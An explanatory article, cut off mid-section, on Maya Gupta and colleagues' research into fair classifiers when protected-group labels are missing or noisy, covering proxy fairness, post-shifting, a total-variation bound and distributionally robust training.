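# Maya Gupta's work on fairness when protected-group labels are missing or noisy

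## Why fairness methods need group labels, and why the labels are often missing

Maya Gupta is a machine-learning researcher who joined Google in 2012 after working as an associate professor of electrical engineering at the University of Washington. At Google she ran the GlassBox team, which worked on making machine learning controllable, according to a biography from the Sloan Film Summit. People who train a classifier often do not know which group each person in their data belongs to, which makes it harder to make the classifier fair. Gupta co-wrote two papers on this problem while at Google. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) enforced fairness on substitute groups that they could observe. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) bounded the error of trusting group labels that are sometimes wrong, and trained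 classifiers against the worst case.

Both papers concern group fairness, which means comparing a classifier's decisions across protected groups. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases, each with a label giving the correct answer, to sort new cases into two classes, positive and negative. It usually computes a score for each case and compares it with a threshold. A protected group is one, such as a race or gender category, for which someone wants the classifier to be fair.

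For example, a bank might use a classifier to approve loans. A positive decision is an approval, and a positive label means the applicant repays. One hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 12 of 40 (30%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
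| All approvals | 66 | 25 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

The classifier is about equally accurate for both groups, but a person in group B who would repay is much less likely to get a loan than a similar person in group A. Whether this is unfair, and how to fix it, depends on the goal the bank adopts.

Under *demographic parity*, every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. The bank's classifier is far from that goal, at 66% against 25%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to the goal itself. A bank could meet it by approving reliable applicants in group A and unreliable ones in group B at the same rate, which can happen unintentionally when the bank has little data on group B. Parity also rules out the perfect classifier, which would approve exactly the 60 repayers in A and the 30 in B.

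*Accurate coverage* means that each group's rate of positive decisions equals its rate of positive labels in the data, which is 60% for group A and 30% for group B. The bank approves six people too many in A and five too few in B. Accurate coverage depends only on the totals, so a bank that approved the wrong thirty people in group B would still meet it. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups, so this bank has to choose between the two goals.

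*Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in every group, which is the share of people approved among those who would repay. In the example, the rates are 90% and 60%. *Equalized odds* also requires the same false positive rate, which is the share approved among those who would default. In the example, this is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria, which Hardt and colleagues considered a main advantage over demographic parity.

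Gupta and colleagues added two goals for the common case where a new classifier replaces one already in use. *Not worse off* means that the new classifier is at least as accurate for each group as the old one. Suppose the bank's replacement gets 88 decisions right in group A and 78 in group B. The total number of correct decisions rises from 163 to 166, but the replacement fails because group B has three fewer than before. *No lost benefits* means that each group receives positive decisions at least as often as before, here at least 66 in A and 25 in B. In a companion work, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), including Gupta, reported that they had encountered such goals in practice but not in the machine-learning literature. In the experience of Gupta and colleagues, "not worse off" is generally the easiest goal to reach without hurting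 accuracy, while equalized odds is impractical for more than two groups.

The word "fair" means little by itself because it can refer to so many goals. Gupta and colleagues said they used it as shorthand for whatever group-specific policy goal a practitioner has picked, and they endorsed no particular goal or stance. They also did not limit the groups to those that discrimination law covers. Their examples include small businesses, farmers, bicyclists and country music fans.

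The gap between A and B could have arisen without anyone at the bank wanting it. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues listed ways this can happen. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples, so a larger group has more influence on the result. If group A supplied 95% of the applicants, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy for A would outweigh a loss of 18 points for B. Small groups also provide less training data. For example, Montana has few Indonesian restaurants, so a recommendation system will struggle to predict which people there would like one.

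A subtler cause is regularisation, a common practice that penalises large parameter values so that a classifier does not fit chance patterns in its training data. Shrinking a parameter that matters to many examples raises the training error noticeably, but shrinking one that matters to only a few barely raises it, so the penalty affects rare groups most. For instance, in a film-rating model with one parameter per actor, actors with few films may get too little of the credit. Old data can also do harm, even if it was accurate at the time. The share of women among American doctors has changed greatly over fifty years, so a classifier trained on data from the whole period learns partly from outdated proportions.

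### Enforcing a goal after training or during it

By 2018 a practitioner could enforce such goals on a finished classifier or build them into its training. The simpler technique is post-shifting, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as separate thresholds for each group. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose score f(x) is above zero, where x is the applicant's features, such as income and past debts. Post-shifting adds a constant β_k to the score of everyone in group k, so the decision depends on f(x) + β_k. To reach equal opportunity, the bank could raise the constant for group B until 27 of its 30 repayers, or 90%, were above zero. More of group B's defaulters would also get loans. Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. For this, Hardt and colleagues generally needed randomness. They used two thresholds per group, with a weighted coin toss for anyone whose score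 falls between them.

They tested the goals on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and a hypothetical lender that profits from borrowers with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone yielded 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. However, under the single threshold, black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

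That result also bears on withholding race from the classifier. Hardt and colleagues called this "fairness through unawareness" and rejected it because other features, in combination, often reveal the protected attribute. Even when they don't, one rule for everyone can produce very different error rates across groups, which the lender could not detect without group labels.

The other technique puts the goal into training itself. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, again with Gupta as a co-author, wrote fairness goals as limits on how often a classifier makes positive predictions on chosen subsets of the data, such as all the women or all the men. In the notation of the 2018 paper, the training problem is:

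minimise Σ_i L(f(x_i; θ), y_i) + R(θ) over θ, subject to J_k(θ) ≤ 0 for each group k

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, L is the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction on example i, whose label is y_i), and R is the regulariser. J_k is the constraint violation of group k, the amount by which the group misses its fairness constraint, so zero or less means that the constraint holds. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples is a rule that each group's acceptance rate be at least 80% of the overall rate:

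J_k(θ) = 0.8 × (acceptance rate over everyone) − (acceptance rate in group k)

The bank approves 91 of 200 applicants, or 45.5%, and 80% of that rate is 36.4%. Group A's approval rate is 66%, so its violation is −0.296 and it meets the constraint by a wide margin. Group B's approval rate is 25%, so its violation is 0.114, and training would have to continue until it found a θ that reduced this violation to zero.

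Acceptance rates are computationally difficult to constrain because they count decisions, and a count jumps whenever a decision flips, while standard training relies on smooth changes. Goh and colleagues replaced the jump with a gradual ramp and solved a series of easier approximations, but only for linear classifiers. Cotter and colleagues later extended constrained training to nonlinear ones. Goh and colleagues tested their method on Adult, a benchmark that uses American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Roughly six times as many men as women in the data were labeled as earning that much. An earlier method had constrained a statistical correlate of the ratio between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. Goh and colleagues' classifier was much more accurate at any given ratio, and it reached ratios that the earlier method could not.

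Post-shifting is much simpler, but Wang and colleagues argue that it may not give the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness goal. Hardt and colleagues had shown that post-shifting is close to optimal when the original score is, but a practitioner cannot count on having such a score.

Both techniques need group labels, but at different stages. The bank must know the group of each person in its training data to choose the constants β_k, and the group of every new applicant to apply them. Constrained training needs the labels to compute J_k, since the acceptance rate in group k is an average over that group's members. After training, the classifier needs only x, which doesn't have to include the group.

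### Missing labels and wrong ones

Gupta and colleagues gave three reasons why labels may be missing: privacy, expense, and a failure to foresee the need when collecting the data. Interviews with practitioners suggest that the problem is common. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues spoke to 38 people from 26 organisations. Most worked at for-profit technology companies, and most were in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had age and gender. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race, so most did not try to check their systems for racial bias. A product manager in social media told the interviewers, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

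Group labels are often missing partly because of European privacy law, which shaped practice even at American firms. The General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include race but not gender or age. Few interviewees thought the regulation banned collecting such data outright, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk, and many requests stalled because of the principle of collecting no more data than necessary.

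American law can directly restrict lenders' collection and use of group labels. According to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the federal bank regulator's examination manual, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless a law requires the information or a narrow exception applies, such as a self-test for discrimination. A creditor also may not consider these attributes in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. On its face, this second rule would stop a bank from post-shifting loan scores by race, even if it had perfect labels.

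Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must collect data on race and sex. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019), in *Awareness in Practice*, traced the difference to two statutes of the mid-1970s and found no obvious reason for it. The Federal Reserve twice considered letting other lenders collect the data voluntarily and in 2003 decided against it, partly for fear that collecting it would lead to discrimination. Hardt and colleagues used credit scores from a Federal Reserve study that Congress had ordered. To obtain race for that study, the Federal Reserve had to combine credit records with Social Security data, which an ordinary lender could not have done.

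The European Union has since loosened its rules somewhat. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that providers may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and that they must delete the special-category data once they have corrected the bias. Because the labels must be deleted, they suit constrained training better than post-shifting, which needs them again for each new decision.

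Existing group labels may be wrong. Wang and colleagues pointed to survey respondents who hide or adjust their answers because they fear discrimination or because some answers about religion, politics or sexual orientation are more socially acceptable. Records also go out of date, as ten-year-old census data does. Many large image collections have no group labels, so researchers predict them with another classifier, which makes mistakes. Postcodes often stand in for socioeconomic group, although neighbours' incomes can differ considerably. Even the compulsory mortgage records contain guesses. Bogen and colleagues note that when applicants decline to state their race or sex, lenders may infer it from appearance and surname.

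In 2013 federal authorities found that Ally Financial, an American car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. An $80 million settlement followed, but no one had a record of which customers belonged to a minority, so the consumer-finance regulator estimated race from surnames and addresses. Because of errors in these estimates, some white borrowers received compensation cheques.

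Fairness constraints can go wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues use the term "naïve approach" for enforcing constraints on noisy groups, meaning the recorded or predicted ones, as if they were the true groups. The classifier may then satisfy every constraint for the noisy groups but still violate one for a true group.

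## 2018: enforcing fairness on proxy groups

A bank may have no record of its applicants' race, not even an unreliable one. Gupta and colleagues proposed that it enforce the fairness goal on other groups that it can observe, in the hope that the improvement carries over to the protected groups. They called these other groups proxy groups and the strategy proxy fairness. One of their examples is a college that uses applicants' last names in place of ethnic background. Unlike a noisy group, a proxy group does not have to be a guess at the protected group. One of their experiments uses gender as the proxy for race.

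### How the method works

Suppose the bank knows which branch each applicant used. It can then post-shift its classifier's score f(x) by branch instead of by race:

f̃(x) = f(x) + Σ_k β_k g̃_k

Here g̃_k is 1 for applicants who used branch k and 0 for everyone else. The bank picks the constants β_k that bring the branches as close as possible to the fairness goal on its training data. It does not need to know anyone's race to choose or apply the constants. Other group-based fairness methods could also use proxy groups, but all of the paper's experiments used post-shifting.

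Without race labels, the bank also cannot check whether the strategy worked. In their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, which treats proxy fairness as a separate category, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that a weakly related proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Gupta and colleagues could check their results because their datasets included the true groups.

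They measured unfairness on those true groups in two ways. *Mean coverage error* is the average gap between a group's rate of positive decisions and its rate of positive labels. In the earlier example, the bank's gaps are 6 points for group A and 5 for group B, so the error is 5.5 points. *Mean equal opportunity error* is the average gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall one. The bank approves 80% of all repayers, but 90% of those in A and 60% of those in B, so the gaps are 10 and 20 points and the error is 15 points. Both averages weight every group equally, regardless of size.

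The constants β_k are extra parameters, which might make a classifier fairer just by making it more accurate. As a control, Gupta and colleagues also fitted them for accuracy on the training data instead of fairness. If the control reduces the error as much as the proxy method does, fitting for fairness has added nothing.

### When a proxy should help

The paper's theory of good proxies covers constrained training, where the fairness goal shapes all the parameters θ. Each possible setting of θ is a point in space. The settings that meet the true groups' constraints form one region, and those that meet the proxy groups' constraints form another. Training without constraints gives a point θ\*, and training with the proxy constraints gives θ^c. Training with the true constraints would give θ^u, which the practitioner wants but cannot compute.

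Gupta and colleagues proved a lemma under three assumptions:

- Both regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.
- The two regions overlap.
- The Hessian of the training objective (the matrix of its second derivatives) is a scaled identity matrix, meaning that the objective curves equally in every direction.

The lemma's conclusion is that θ^c is no farther from the overlap than θ\* is.

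The proof uses projection, which means moving to the nearest point of a region. When the objective curves equally in every direction, its value depends only on the distance from θ\*, so the best point in the proxy region, θ^c, is the one nearest to θ\*. Any point z in the overlap also lies in the convex proxy region, so the angle at θ^c between θ\* and z is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, some point between θ^c and z would be nearer to θ\*. The side from θ\* to z is opposite this angle, so it is the longest side of the triangle, and θ^c is at least as close to z as θ\* is.

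These assumptions are strong. Gupta and colleagues treat the constraints as linear inequalities in the parameters, which makes the regions convex. With linear classifiers, only linear approximations to standard fairness metrics have this linear form, because acceptance rates change in jumps, though Gupta and colleagues state that the metrics themselves have it. Real training objectives also tend to curve much more in some directions than in others.

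Even when the assumptions hold, being closer to the overlap is not the same as being fairer. Gupta and colleagues illustrated this with four cases:

- **Case A:** θ^c lands inside the true region. The classifier is fair to the protected groups, but it loses more accuracy than it would have under the true constraints.
- **Case B:** θ^c is closer to the overlap but still outside the true region. Fairness improves if it depends only on the distance to the overlap. If the overlap is far from θ^u, fairness may get worse.
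- **Case C:** θ\* already met the true constraints, so the proxy constraints only cost accuracy.
- **Case D:** The regions do not overlap, so the lemma does not apply. Enforcing the proxy constraints can make both fairness and accuracy worse than doing nothing.

Gupta and colleagues state that θ^c will still meet the true constraints in Case C, but this does not follow from the lemma. For example, a classifier might have two parameters, a and b, with a true constraint b ≤ 0 and a proxy constraint b ≥ a. The unconstrained solution a = 2, b = 0 meets the true constraint. The nearest point that meets the proxy constraint is a = 1, b = 1. It is closer to the overlap, as the lemma requires (about 1.4 away instead of 2), but it violates the true constraint.

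Gupta and colleagues concluded that a few loose proxy constraints can safely produce some gain, while a larger and stricter set might hurt the protected groups. Their experiments do not test the lemma directly, because post-shifting does not change θ. Wang and colleagues cite a later proof by Awasthi and co-authors that post-processing based on noisy groups does no harm under certain independence assumptions.

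### Five case studies

Gupta and colleagues ran four case studies on data from a large internet company and one on the Adult census benchmark. The company's classifiers were lattice models, a nonlinear type built from interpolated look-up tables. The table gives the mean coverage error for the true groups on test data, in percentage points. The last two rows come from a second round of the language and country study, which shifted only the ten largest groups.

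| True groups | Proxy groups | No shift | Proxy, fitted for fairness | Proxy, fitted for accuracy (control) | True groups, fitted for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 business sizes | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 9.17 | 0.31 |
| 500 providers | 100 size buckets | 16.11 | 13.94 | not reported | 6.31 |
| 5 races (Adult) | Gender | 3.73 | 2.23 | 3.77 | 2.14 |
| 2 genders (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 3.62 | 0.48 |
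| 16 regions | Chain or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 7.92 | 2.57 |
| 24 languages | 10 largest countries | 24.02 | 23.83 | 24.33 | 22.84 |
| 35 countries | 10 largest languages | 21.85 | 20.81 | 21.39 | 21.23 |

The business-size study is the most convincing. Its classifier decides whether to recommend a local business, and the goal was accurate coverage for small, medium and large businesses. The proxy was the number of user-submitted photos, split into three equal groups. With 5.2 million training examples and a million test examples, chance is unlikely to explain the result. Using the proxy cut the error by 29%, which Gupta and colleagues round to a third, while test accuracy fell only from 56.51% to 56.43%. The control barely changed the error, so the gain came from the fairness goal. However, shifting on the true sizes removed almost all of the error.

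In the provider study, the classifier decides whether to show a result from one of 500 providers. The proxy groups were buckets of providers with similar numbers of training examples. Finer buckets reduced the error more, from 16.11 to 15.90 with two buckets, 14.96 with 50 and 13.94 with 100. They also lowered accuracy more, from 66.78% to 65.90% with 100 buckets. Shifting on the providers themselves lowered accuracy further, to 65.33%, but reduced the error by more than four times as much as using 100 buckets. The buckets therefore lost more accuracy for each point of fairness gained. Gupta and colleagues did not report an accuracy control for the buckets.

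The results on the Adult dataset surprised Gupta and her coauthors. They removed race and gender from the classifier's inputs, then used each as the proxy for the other. Shifting by gender reduced the coverage error for race almost as much as shifting by race did, partly because the race correction generalised badly. It brought the error to zero on the training data but only to 2.14 on the test data, while the gender correction left 0.76 on the training data and 2.23 on the test data. Shifting by race reduced the coverage error for gender a little over half as much as shifting by gender did.

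Some of these gains may depend little on the choice of proxy. If each proxy group's rate of positive decisions matches its rate of positive labels, the same is true of the whole dataset, whatever the groups are. A classifier that makes too few positive decisions for everyone would therefore become fairer to most true groups under almost any proxy. Adding one constant to everyone's score would have isolated this effect, but the paper includes no such test. The effect was probably small in the provider study, where using two buckets hardly helped.

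The chain study used a deliberately poor proxy. The classifier decides whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The true groups were 16 international regions, and the proxy was whether the business was known to belong to a chain. The error fell by 8% (Gupta and colleagues say 10%), and accuracy fell from 84.82% to 84.43%. There were only 3,854 test examples, spread very unevenly over the regions, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the 0.35-point drop in error could be chance. Fitting a constant for each region purely for accuracy lowered the error further, to 3.25, and raised accuracy to 85.24%.

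### Too many groups, too little data

The last study concerned a classifier that decides whether to add a result to a list of recommendations. The data covered 24 languages and 35 countries, and each grouping served as the proxy for the other. Three-quarters of the examples were in English and two-thirds came from the United States, which left many groups tiny.

At first Gupta and colleagues fitted a constant for every language or every country. The constants overfitted, matching chance patterns in the training data. Shifting by language cut the language error from 12.05 to zero on the training data but raised it from 24.02 to 25.31 on the test data. Shifting by country raised the country error from 21.85 to 24.14. Having the true labels did not help, because the groups were too small to estimate the right constants from.

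They then shifted only the ten largest languages or countries, each with at least 300 training examples. They reported that the proxy groups achieved "roughly half the fairness metric improvement of the true groups", but the test figures do not match this for either proxy. Using countries as a proxy for languages reduced the error by 0.19 points, about a sixth of the 1.18-point reduction from using the true groups. Using languages as a proxy for countries reduced it by 1.04 points, more than the 0.62 points from using the true groups, probably because a large language such as English covers many small countries that the ten-country correction left untouched. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the error lay in the small groups that received no correction.

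A companion paper, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), offered a more general remedy for constraints that hold in training but fail on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues framed training as a game between two players, one fitting the classifier's parameters on the training data and the other enforcing the constraints on a separate validation dataset. The classifier then cannot meet the constraints just by memorising its training examples. In their experiments, the constraints held up significantly better on new data.

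### Equal opportunity did not transfer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the Adult study with equal opportunity as the goal. With gender as the proxy, the test error for race fell only from 8.66 to 8.53, and the training error rose from 6.06 to 7.66. With race as the proxy, the test error for gender fell from 6.04 to 5.58. They acknowledged that the proxies "barely help". The accuracy control did better, with 8.14 for race and 5.40 for gender, so these small gains are not evidence for proxy fairness.

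It is unclear how much the equal opportunity corrections reduce accuracy, because the paper lists the same accuracies for them as for the accurate coverage corrections, 85.19% for gender and 85.21% for race. Different goals should produce different constants and therefore different decisions, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, had more success on the same dataset. They trained a neural network with a penalty on the gap between men and women, and the gap between white and non-white people also narrowed, to 3.8 percentage points at best. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they used two racial categories instead of five, applied the penalty during training, and compared false positive rates instead of true positive rates. Any of these differences could explain why fairness transferred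 in one study and not in the other.

### Why some goals are harder

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues used ROC curves to explain why some fairness goals are harder to reach than others, drawing on many experiments they did not report. As the bank lowers its threshold, it approves more repayers and also more defaulters. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, from the bottom left corner (nobody approved) to the top right (everybody approved). A perfect classifier reaches the top left corner, where the bank approves every repayer and no defaulter. Each group has its own curve, and the group's threshold selects one point on it, called the operating point.

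Accurate coverage requires each group's operating point to lie on a particular line:

true positive rate + false positive rate × (share of negative labels / share of positive labels) = 1

In the bank's group B, 70% of applicants would default and 30% would repay, a ratio of 2.33. The current operating point gives 0.60 + 0.10 × 2.33 = 0.83, which is below 1 because the bank approves too few people in B. Each group has its own line, which always crosses the group's ROC curve and passes through the corner that represents perfect classification. A better classifier can therefore move each group's operating point along its line towards that corner and still meet the goal, whatever happens to the other groups.

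Equal opportunity makes each group's threshold depend on the others', because all the operating points must lie at the same height. Hardt and colleagues showed that separate thresholds can always achieve this if the curves are continuous. But if the bank becomes better at recognising repayers in group A and no better in group B, it may be able to use the improvement only to approve fewer defaulters in A, because approving more of A's repayers would reopen the gap between the groups. Gupta and colleagues also suspected that equal opportunity is fragile because it depends on how labels are distributed within each group. Equalized odds generally needs randomness because the groups' curves may not meet at any useful point.

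Equal accuracy, the goal of being right equally often for every group, tends to reduce accuracy for the other groups to the level of the group that is hardest to classify. This risk grows with the number of groups. Gupta and colleagues found that, in the worst cases, only a useless classifier, such as a random one, could meet a fairness goal. In the best cases, a fairness constraint acted as mild regularisation and slightly improved test accuracy.

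The results in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis in its conclusion that proxies should work better for goals that go along with accuracy. Gupta and colleagues give equal opportunity as an example of such a goal, but their proxies failed for it. In their accuracy controls, fitting the constants for accuracy reduced the equal opportunity error in three of four test comparisons but increased the coverage error in 13 of 17. Proxies helped with coverage, even though it mostly conflicted with accuracy, and did almost nothing for equal opportunity, which mostly agreed with it. Equal opportunity was tested on only one dataset, which is too little to settle the matter, but the paper's results do not support the hypothesis.

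Gupta and colleagues acknowledged testing only two goals and cautioned that proxy fairness can overfit and reduce accuracy. They also guessed that proxies will work better with less flexible models. A simple model has few parameters, so a change made for the proxy groups is more likely to affect the protected groups too, while a flexible model can adjust its decisions for the proxy groups alone. They did not test this and left the effect of model complexity an open question.

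## 2020: a bound for noisy labels and two robust training methods

The 2018 paper gave no bound on how unfair a classifier could be to the protected groups after meeting its constraints on the proxy groups. In 2020, Wang and colleagues, again including Gupta, derived such a bound for the naive approach, which enforces the constraints on the noisy groups. They treat proxy fairness as an instance of this approach. They also developed two training methods that use knowledge of the labelling errors to make the constraints hold for the true groups as well.

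### How far the naive approach can miss

Let G be a person's true group and Ĝ the noisy one. The constraint violation of true group j is an average over its members:

J_j(θ) = E[h(θ, X, Y) | G = j]

Here X and Y are a person's features and label, E is the average, and h is what one person contributes to it. For demographic parity, h is 1 if the classifier accepts the person and 0 otherwise, minus the overall acceptance rate. J_j is then the amount by which group j's acceptance rate exceeds the overall rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if no group exceeds it, all the groups have the same rate. Averaging over the people with Ĝ = j instead gives the noisy group's violation, Ĵ_j(θ).

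The answer depends on how much the true and noisy versions of a group differ. Wang and colleagues measure this by the total variation (TV) distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. For example, if 70% of a true group but only 50% of the noisy group earn more than $40,000, the TV distance between them is at least 0.2. Here p_j is the distribution of features and labels in true group j, and p̂_j is the distribution in noisy group j.

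**Theorem 1.** Suppose that Ĵ_j(θ) ≤ 0 for every group, that the TV distance between p_j and p̂_j is at most γ_j, and that h differs by at most 1 between any two people. Then J_j(θ) ≤ γ_j for every group.

The proof compares J_j and Ĵ_j, which are averages of the same function over two distributions. With demographic parity, "the classifier accepts this person" is an event, so its probability differs between the two distributions by at most the TV distance. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem extends this bound to any function whose values span at most 1. J_j therefore exceeds Ĵ_j by at most γ_j, and since Ĵ_j is at most zero, J_j is at most γ_j.

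Measuring the TV distance directly requires knowing the true groups of the people in the data. Wang and colleagues therefore bound it by the share of a group's members who have the wrong label, which is easier to estimate.

**Lemma 1.** If the noise leaves the size of group j unchanged, so that P(G = j) = P(Ĝ = j), then the TV distance between p_j and p̂_j is at most P(G ≠ Ĝ | G = j).

The bound holds because the correctly labelled people belong to both versions of the group. The two versions are equally large, so these people make up the same share of each, and their contributions cancel for any event. Any difference must come from the members whom the labels miss and the outsiders who replace them. The difference is largest when the event is true of everyone in one of these sets and no one in the other, and it then equals the mislabelled share.

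A small second dataset that records both G and Ĝ can provide an estimate of that share, even if it lacks the features and labels. General knowledge can also provide one. For example, if someone assigns each postcode its most common socioeconomic group, census data will show how often the assignment is wrong.

The condition on group size is easy to break, however. Suppose that group A has 900 people and group B has 100, and that 10% of each carry the other group's label. The noisy group B then contains 90 true members and 90 people from A. Because half of the noisy group doesn't belong there, the TV distance could be as large as 0.5, five times the mislabelling rate. Labelling everyone in a postcode with its most common group also tends to enlarge the bigger groups. For any group sizes, the TV distance is at most the larger of the share of the true group that the labels miss (here 10%) and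 the share of the noisy group that doesn't belong there (here 50%).

Theorem 1 is also weaker than it looks for some goals, such as limiting gaps in true positive rates. A true positive rate is an average over only part of a group, so Wang and colleagues multiply the group's shortfall by half its share of positive labels, and the theorem bounds the result. In the bank's group B, 30% of applicants would repay, so the multiplier is 0.15. With γ_j = 0.2, the shortfall in the true positive rate could be as large as 0.2 / 0.15, or 133 percentage points, which is no limit because a shortfall can't exceed 100 points. The theorem usually permits leaving out the factor of one half, but that still allows a shortfall of 67 points.

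### An example that reaches the bound

For demographic parity, the bound can be exact. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 20% of each group have the wrong label.

| | People | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True A, labelled A | 800 | 500 (62.5%) |
| True A, labelled B | 200 | 200 (100%) |
| True B, labelled B | 800 | 300 (37.5%) |
| True B, labelled A | 200 | 0 (0%) |

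Noisy group A consists of the first and last rows, noisy group B consists of the two middle rows, and the classifier accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in each. An auditor with only the noisy labels would see equal acceptance rates of 50%. But the classifier accepts 700 people who truly belong to A and 300 who truly belong to B, so the true rates are 70% and 30%. Group A's true rate exceeds the overall rate by 0.2, which equals the bound from Theorem 1 and Lemma 1.

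The damage comes from the link between decisions and labelling errors. The classifier accepts every mislabelled member of A and rejects every mislabelled member of B. A less extreme version could occur when the labels come from postcodes and people who live outside their group's usual areas have unusual incomes for that group, or when the classifier uses the noisy label as an input.

Without such a link, parity carries over exactly. Suppose that, within each true group, the classifier accepts mislabelled people at the same rate as everyone else: a in group A and b in group B. The rates for the noisy groups are then:

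- noisy A: 0.8a + 0.2b
- noisy B: 0.2a + 0.8b

The difference between them is 0.6 × (a − b), which is zero only if a equals b. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved the general version for two groups in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. The noisy gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the combined shares of outsiders in the two noisy groups, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. They tighten the tolerance by the same factor. A practitioner who wants a true gap of at most 5 points would enforce at most 3 points on the noisy groups, using any existing method for fair training.

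Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, extended the exact result to any number of groups for one kind of noise. They studied randomised response, in which each person protects their privacy by reporting their true group with a fixed probability and otherwise naming another group at random. If the classifier ignores the reported group, it satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds for the reported groups exactly when it does so for the true ones. If it uses the reported group, this can fail, and Mozannar and colleagues constructed a case in which equalized odds held for the reported groups but not for the true ones. Their warning applies especially to methods such as post-shifting, which need the reported group for every decision.

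Wang and colleagues wanted methods that work without any such independence, including for classifiers that take the noisy group as an input.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Theorem 1 limits the violation but does not prevent it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model so that the constraints hold for every data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. Hashimoto and co-authors had earlier used DRO without any group information, to protect whichever group might be worst off. Wang and colleagues had some knowledge of the noise, so they could consider a narrower set of distributions and pursue fairness goals that compare groups with each other.

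For each group j, they consider all distributions p̃_j within TV distance γ_j of the noisy group's distribution p̂_j. This set is a "ball" with the noisy group at its centre. As long as γ_j is a valid upper bound, the true group's distribution lies somewhere inside. The training problem is:

minimise f(θ) over θ, subject to max E[h(θ, X, Y)] ≤ 0 for each group j

Here f(θ) is the average training loss. The maximum is over all distributions p̃_j in group j's ball, and the average inside it is taken under p̃_j. A classifier that satisfies the constraint for the worst distribution in the ball also satisfies it for the true group.

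On an actual dataset, a distribution is a set of weights, one for each person, that add up to 1. The method then works as follows:

1. Give each of the n_j members of noisy group j a weight of 1/n_j, and everyone else in the dataset a weight of zero. These weights represent p̂_j.
2. Let an imaginary adversary shift up to a share γ_j of the total weight from some people to others, including people outside the noisy group, so as to make the constraint violation as large as possible. This is the inner maximum.
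3. Adjust θ by a small step that reduces the training loss plus a penalty for each group. The penalty is the group's violation multiplied by a price λ_j.
4. Raise λ_j if group j's constraint fails under the adversary's weights, and lower it if the constraint has room to spare.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last round, keep the classifier with the lowest loss among those that met all the robust constraints.

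In practice, the adversary takes one small step each time to increase the violation, rather than solving its problem from scratch. The algorithm then projects the weights onto the ball, replacing them with the nearest set inside it. This procedure, called projected gradient descent-ascent, updates θ by gradient descent and the Lagrange multipliers and weights by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues simplified it from an algorithm by Namkoong and Duchi. They also replaced the counts in the constraints with hinge functions, which change gradually and never understate the count.

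With demographic parity, the worst case is easy to find by hand. The adversary moves weight from rejected people to accepted ones, which raises the group's acceptance rate by γ_j, to a maximum of 100%. In the example, the rate rises from 50% to 70%, which is the true rate for group A.

### Soft group assignments

At lower acceptance rates, DRO guards against cases that cannot occur. Suppose the classifier accepts only 10% of each noisy group, or 200 people in total. DRO has to allow for an acceptance rate of 30% in true group A, because the adversary can shift 20% of the weight onto accepted people, which counts some of them more than once. But A has 1,000 members, so even if all 200 accepted people belonged to it, its acceptance rate would be only 20%.

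The second method avoids this by letting the adversary vary only the probabilities that a person belongs to each true group, called soft group assignments. Each person's weight in the data stays fixed.

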